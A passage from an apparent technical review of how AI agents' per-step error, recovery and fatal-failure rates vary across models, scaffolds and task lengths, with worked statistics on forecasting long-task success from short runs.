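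Repeated runs would help settle the question. If one model recovers in four of five runs of a task and another in none, luck is an unlikely explanation. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses repeated runs to divide the variation in benchmark scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and differences between runs of the same pair. Without repeats, an analyst can't separate the interaction from the differences between runs.

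### Rare transitions and shrinkage

GPT-4o-mini made only 15 claims across 64 conditions, so most conditions have none. If an agent never makes a certain transition in a condition, maximum likelihood sets that transition's probability to zero and the coefficient goes to minus infinity. Fatal errors are likely to cause the same problem for b.

Shrinkage pulls such estimates towards the average of the other agents. Suppose the average agent has r = 0.20, and the analyst gives that average the weight of 20 steps in error. An agent with three recoveries in four steps then gets an estimate of (3 + 4)/(4 + 20) = 0.29 instead of 0.75. An agent with 300 recoveries in 400 steps gets 0.72, because its 400 steps far outweigh the 20 given to the average.

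This works like the constant that TraceToChain adds to every count, except that it pulls each estimate toward the other agents' rates, and the spread between agents can determine how strongly. A regression does the same thing when it treats agents as random effects or penalizes large coefficients. The estimates are more accurate on average, but they will be wrong for an agent that really is unusual and has few runs, so an analyst should report the counts as well.

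### When model, scaffold and task change together

A regression cannot separate the effects of factors that always occur together. All the web runs in ReInBench come from GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct, and neither appears in the OSWorld runs. The indicators for GPT-5, SeeAct and web tasks are therefore identical, so the lower recovery share on the web could come from any of the three. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) makes a similar criticism of trace studies that compare scaffolds running different models.

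Rahman and colleagues claim that recovery in their data depends on the task and the feedback from the environment, not on the scaffold. Their evidence is that the same pattern of failure appears under all four coding scaffolds, and that the differences between scaffolds follow the tasks each one ran. But most of the scaffolds ran in only one domain:

| Scaffold | Software engineering | Computer use (terminal) |
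|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | yes | yes |
| SWE-agent | yes | no |
| OpenHands | yes | no |
| Terminus 2 | no | yes |

Agents solved the task after a first mistake far more often in software runs than in terminal runs. For OpenHands and Terminus 2, this gap could reflect the scaffold as easily as the domain. Only mini-SWE-agent lets us compare domains with the scaffold held fixed, and the paper doesn't report its recovery share in each domain.

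With those figures, an analyst could fit a regression that estimates an average effect for each scaffold and one for the domain. The regression would have five parameters and the table has five filled cells, so it would fit perfectly whatever the data were. The analyst couldn't use it to test whether a scaffold helps more in one domain than in the other. The feedback explanation is plausible, but the design doesn't rule out an effect of the scaffold.

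The source data might fill the gaps, because Li and colleagues, who supplied many of these runs, ran each benchmark under all four scaffolds with five models. However, their filters may affect the scaffolds differently. OpenHands runs average 43.9 steps and mini-SWE-agent runs 19.9, so dropping solved runs of fewer than ten steps probably removes more successes from mini-SWE-agent. Some of those successes may have included a quick recovery.

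### Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

Several studies have run the same models in the same scaffolds on the same tasks. The most thorough, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and also repeated runs. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent with nothing changed. On a larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over four models.

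One exception was that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the output limit. Another was that it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A regression with one coefficient per scaffold would average these opposite effects together and hide them, so it needs an interaction between scaffold and model.

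Training can create such interactions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. For this reason, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) includes a scaffold that none of its models could have seen in training.

Scaffolds can also change how runs end. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points across scaffolds. But 14 of the 100 OpenHands-SDK runs were classified as plausible but wrong solutions, while no Goose or OpenCode runs were. OpenHands-SDK and Goose had a limit of 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. An analyst comparing recovery between these scaffolds would have to model stopping and censoring separately.

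All of these experiments measure success, not q and r. Differences in the two rates can offset each other and leave success unchanged, as with agents C and D. For example, a scaffold that shows more test results might speed up recovery, while its longer prompts cause more errors. The scaffold could therefore affect recovery even though its effects on success are small.

*Failure as a Process* probably has the best available data for that question, since it ran every model in every scaffold on the same tasks and published its annotations. Averaged over the models, the success rate is 30% in MiniSWE, 34% in OpenHands and 38% in Terminus2. Across the scaffolds, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranges from 19% to 40%, and Qwen3 Coder from 29% to 31%. But each model's rate in a given scaffold comes from about 85 runs and has a standard error of about five points. The variation left after allowing for the average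 effect of each model and scaffold is roughly what chance would produce.

The paper doesn't report recovery for each pair of model and scaffold. About 1,617 runs contain an error, or 77 per pair. With so few runs, two pairs would need to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. Pooling the seven models gives each scaffold about 540 runs with an error, enough to detect a difference of five or six points. This would directly test whether the scaffold affects recovery, although errors might still differ in difficulty between scaffolds.

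## 23,392 episodes: predicting long tasks from short ones

Short runs are cheap and plentiful, but developers often want to know how an agent will do on much longer tasks. They can use the fitted values of q, r and b to forecast performance on a run of any length. The forecast is only useful if long tasks behave like short ones, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on how similar they are.

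*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed episodes. The tasks are divided evenly among three domains and four duration classes, which are based on how long a person would probably need. The table shows results for the simpler scaffold. Partial credit is the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completed.

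| Duration class | Human time | Mean success | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Long | 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Very long | over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The slight rise at the end probably means little. Each class has its own 99 tasks, so a slightly easier set would raise the scores of all ten models. If the tasks' average success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about four points between two classes. Software also kept getting worse while the other two domains improved.

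The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. An analyst forecasting from per-step rates therefore can't infer the number of steps from the duration class.

### A test of constant failure per step

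If every step has the same chance of ruining the run, the success rate on a task four times as long should be the shorter task's success rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Khanal and colleagues assumed that long tasks are about four times as long, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%. The model succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks. They also found that Mistral Nemo did worse than predicted on medium tasks, and concluded that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would imply.

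That conclusion depends on the factor of four, which they assumed rather than measured. It is about right for their software examples, where a short task takes four to six steps and a long one 15 to 25. For documents, the factor is less than two. A factor of 5.4 would remove the gap for Qwen3 30B.

The same calculation for the other models gives a different picture:

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
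|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

Eight of the ten models did at least as well on long tasks as a constant failure rate predicts. Six of the ten fell short of that prediction on medium tasks, with a factor of two. These results hardly settle the question, and differences in difficulty between tasks could also hide a faster decline, as they could in METR's data.

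Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to errors that are positively correlated across steps, which seems backwards. Suppose each of two steps is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right 81% of the time, but if the errors always occur together, both are right 90% of the time. At a fixed error rate per step, positive correlation makes flawless runs more common. A faster decline requires errors to become more frequent as the run goes on, or the longer tasks to be harder per step.

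One of their results suggests that the longer tasks were also harder. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's episodes that ended before the agent completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The first part is usually the easiest, and errors have had little time to accumulate by then.

### From fitted rates to a forecast

Powers of the three-state matrix give the exact forecast, but for long runs there is a simpler formula. Let w be the share of surviving runs that are in error, once this share has settled down. At each step, a fraction q(1 − w) of the surviving runs enters the error state and a fraction (r + b)w leaves it. Setting these equal gives w ≈ q/(q + r + b). A fraction b of the runs in error fails at each step, so the long-run failure rate is

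$$h\approx\frac{qb}{q+r+b}.$$

This ignores how failures shrink the pool of surviving runs. Accounting for this gives the exact equation h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0. When h is small, h² is negligible, and dropping it gives the same formula.

With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, here are the exact results for two recovery rates:

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run failure rate per step | 0.0046 | 0.0067 |
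| Survival to step 20 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Survival to step 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Survival to step 500 | 0.10 | 0.035 |

The two agents look almost the same over 20 steps, but at 500 steps one is nearly three times as likely to have survived. (Survival is still not success.)

It would take about 1,000 runs of 20 steps to distinguish an agent with r = 0.15 from one with r = 0.25 using survival alone, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. This assumes the analyst already knows q and b. With correct state labels, about 130 steps in error are enough. A 20-step run contains between 1.5 and two such steps on average, so fewer than 100 runs would do if the steps are roughly independent.

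Distinguishing two recovery rates is easier than forecasting a long run. Suppose an analyst has 100 correctly labelled runs of 20 steps from the agent with r = 0.25 and happens to estimate all three rates exactly right. The sampling error in h is still a factor of about two in either direction:

| Steps | Forecast survival | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.86–0.96 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.41–0.80 |
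| 500 | 0.10 | 0.01–0.32 |

The probability of surviving N steps is roughly e^(−hN), so a given error in h distorts the forecast more for longer runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from b, because 100 short runs contain only about eight fatal errors. Starting extra runs from known errors and counting how many of those errors become fatal may improve the forecast more than collecting more ordinary runs.

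These intervals also assume that the model is right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Singh, 2026) studies a related problem, the joint reliability of several agents whose failures depend on each other. It proves that bootstrap bounds from a fitted dependence model become less likely to hold for the true reliability as the data grow, because more data narrow the bounds around the model's answer without shrinking the gap between that answer and the truth. A forecast from 100,000 short runs could therefore have a very narrow interval that misses the true value.

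### Do the rates stay the same?

The forecast assumes that q, r and b stay constant throughout a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested a similar assumption with nine models and 10,664 runs of artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances, with two to 32 steps. A constant failure rate per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

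Within long runs, however, the accuracy of individual steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising failure rate. Constant error and recovery rates could also produce the decline if recovery is rare, since one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong. Step accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from self-conditioning.

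The clearest warning against extrapolating from short tasks comes from one in which the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight steps and 13% at 16. If the failure rate per step were constant, the eight-step result would imply 76% success at 16 steps. The published success rates are all consistent with 15 trials each, so some of the gap could be chance. But even a true success rate of 78% at four steps, about the lowest compatible with 15 successes in 15 trials, would imply 37% at 16 steps under the same assumption, compared with the observed 13%.

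Recovery may also change with task length. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 business tasks of increasing length, whose reference solutions took from about 64,000 to a million tokens of tool use. When part of a task failed its check, agents fixed it within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the shortest tasks and 73.0% on the longest. The rate fell for all five models, by 8 to 22 percentage points. These are rates per check, not per step, and the longer tasks may contain parts that are harder to fix. Still, an estimate of r from the short tasks would probably be too high for the long ones.

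### Does the work stay the same?

The rates are averages over different kinds of work, so they change if long tasks contain a different mix than short ones. Suppose q is 0.10 when the agent is debugging and 0.02 otherwise. If debugging makes up 10% of the steps in short tasks, the average q is 0.028, and with r = 0.25 and b = 0.05 the forecast survival to step 500 is about 0.12. If long tasks are 40% debugging, q is 0.052 and survival is only about 0.02. An analyst can correct for this by estimating rates for each kind of work and weighting them by the mix in the long task, provided every kind appears in the short runs.

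The forecast also depends on whether one averages before or after projecting. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects success of 0.42 at eight steps and 0.24 at 100, but 0.61⁸ is only 0.02. The published figures might come from projecting each combination of model and task separately and then averaging, which would let the most reliable combinations dominate at long lengths. In that case, the figures describe a mix of agents and tasks, and there may be no single agent whose success declines along that curve.

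Long tasks can also contain errors that short ones don't. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) classified failures in HORIZON, a benchmark covering web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. They mark three of their seven categories as rare in short tasks: ignoring an earlier instruction, building on an earlier mistake and losing information that no longer fits in the context. But their main breakdown of failures is by domain, so it doesn't show how quickly these failures become more common as tasks get longer.

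Liu and colleagues measured something close to the third category. Their scaffold summarizes the history once it reaches 200,000 tokens. When a step needed an earlier result that the summary had removed, the agent passed the first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the result was still there. After further attempts, the gap shrank to about two points. Short runs never trigger the summary, so their logs don't show this problem.

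Agents can also fail in a new way on long tasks, by giving up. In the same study, some failed final answers came when the agent had completed less than a quarter of its goals and had more than half of its tool calls left. These made up 2.4% of failed final answers on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest. The three-state matrix has no transition for giving up, and a rate estimated from short tasks would be far too low for long ones.

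Short runs can't rule out rare events either. If an event never occurs in 2,000 steps, its rate could be as high as about 0.0015 per step. At that rate, a run of 500 steps has a 53% chance of containing at least one. If the event is immediately fatal, such as deleting the only copy of the data, it would cut the forecast of 0.10 to less than 0.05.

### Are long tasks just extended short ones?

A long task may be more than a series of short ones, because its parts depend on each other. HORIZON examines this by lengthening tasks, either inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that the success of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. If transition rates were constant, success should decline smoothly. But part of the sharp drop may come from the choice of scale, because they plot success against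 the number of combined subtasks, and each extra subtask can add several actions.

Starting conditions also differ between short and long tasks. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports that robot skills became unreliable when each had to start from wherever the previous one had left the robot. The same skills had worked well from carefully chosen starting positions. Software agents face a similar problem when their earlier work leaves them a messy folder, even if nothing in it is wrong.

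Completing the parts of a long task may not be enough to complete the whole. In *SkillHorizon*, among runs that met at least 90% of their individual goals, the share that also delivered an acceptable final result fell from 95.3% on the shortest tasks to 71.6% on the longest. Models of some long tasks therefore need an extra state or a final step with its own failure rate.

Dependence between parts can also raise the success rate of a long task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on single subtasks that required calls to online services, and on chains of up to 20 such subtasks. If the subtasks failed independently, multiplying their success rates would predict the success rate of the chain. For chains of two, the prediction was 84.3% and the actual rate was 84.4%. For chains of 20, after leaving out two groups of chains that contained most of the tasks no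 model could solve, the prediction was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap. Models that handle the early subtasks in a chain tend to handle the later ones, and the grader checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on. The chains also contain less work than their length suggests. Runs that passed the 20-subtask chains made a median of only 14 tool calls. The gap is therefore evidence that these chains aren't 20 separate tasks in a row, but it is much weaker evidence about whether agents recover from errors.

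### How to test a forecast

A sound test needs nested tasks like those Zhao proposes. The experimenter runs the agent on the short versions, labels the states and fits q, r and b. Before running any long version, they publish the forecast and its interval, the scaffold, the step budget and the number of steps the long task should need. That number is easy to get wrong because agents also spend steps on mistakes. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the three-state matrix, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

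The long runs should include groups of tasks that played no part in the fitting. They should also get enough steps to finish, or the step limit will cause failures that the model doesn't cover. Labeling some of the long runs also helps. If the forecast fails, the labels show whether q rose, r fell or a new kind of error appeared, which can't be determined from success alone.

The forecast then has to be more accurate than simpler curves fitted to the same short runs, such as a constant failure rate or a Weibull curve. This is difficult because the three-state model's own failure rate soon levels off. The rate is lower at the start, so a constant rate fitted to short runs overestimates later survival. With r = 0.25, a constant rate fitted to survival at step 20 predicts survival of 0.14 at step 500 instead of 0.10. With r = 0.15, it predicts 0.073 instead of 0.035. Distinguishing 0.14 from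 0.10 would take nearly 500 runs of 500 steps each.

Changing the agent would be a more revealing test. If a new scaffold raises r from 0.15 to 0.25 on short tasks without affecting q or b, the model predicts that survival to step 500 will nearly triple. A curve fitted to the old scaffold's successes can't predict the effect of the new scaffold.

No published study seems to have fitted a recovery rate on short runs and tested the resulting forecast on longer ones. Wan and colleagues come closest, but their prediction has no recovery term. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) uses a Markov model for invented facts passing through a team of four agents. The model predicted that 10.6% would survive to the end, and 16.2% did, but its transition rates came from a pipeline of the same length.

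Noorain and colleagues fitted a three-state model with recovery rates to chains of up to eight tool calls. Their original scoring made recovery impossible to observe, so the model couldn't estimate the recovery rates. Its estimates of how much an earlier error harms later calls were 0.92 for one agent and 0.73 for another, although the scoring rule had fixed this value at exactly one. The usual checks on the fitting algorithm found no problem because they test only whether the algorithm has done its calculation properly, not whether the data contain enough information to estimate these values.

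The task generator behind *SkillHorizon* could support a proper test of whether short tasks predict long ones, because it can produce tasks of many lengths in the same business environment and checks the same goals repeatedly. An analyst could fit error and recovery rates per check on the shortest tasks, then use them to forecast success on the longest. The published fall in recovery suggests that a forecast with constant rates would be too high, but nobody has calculated by how much.
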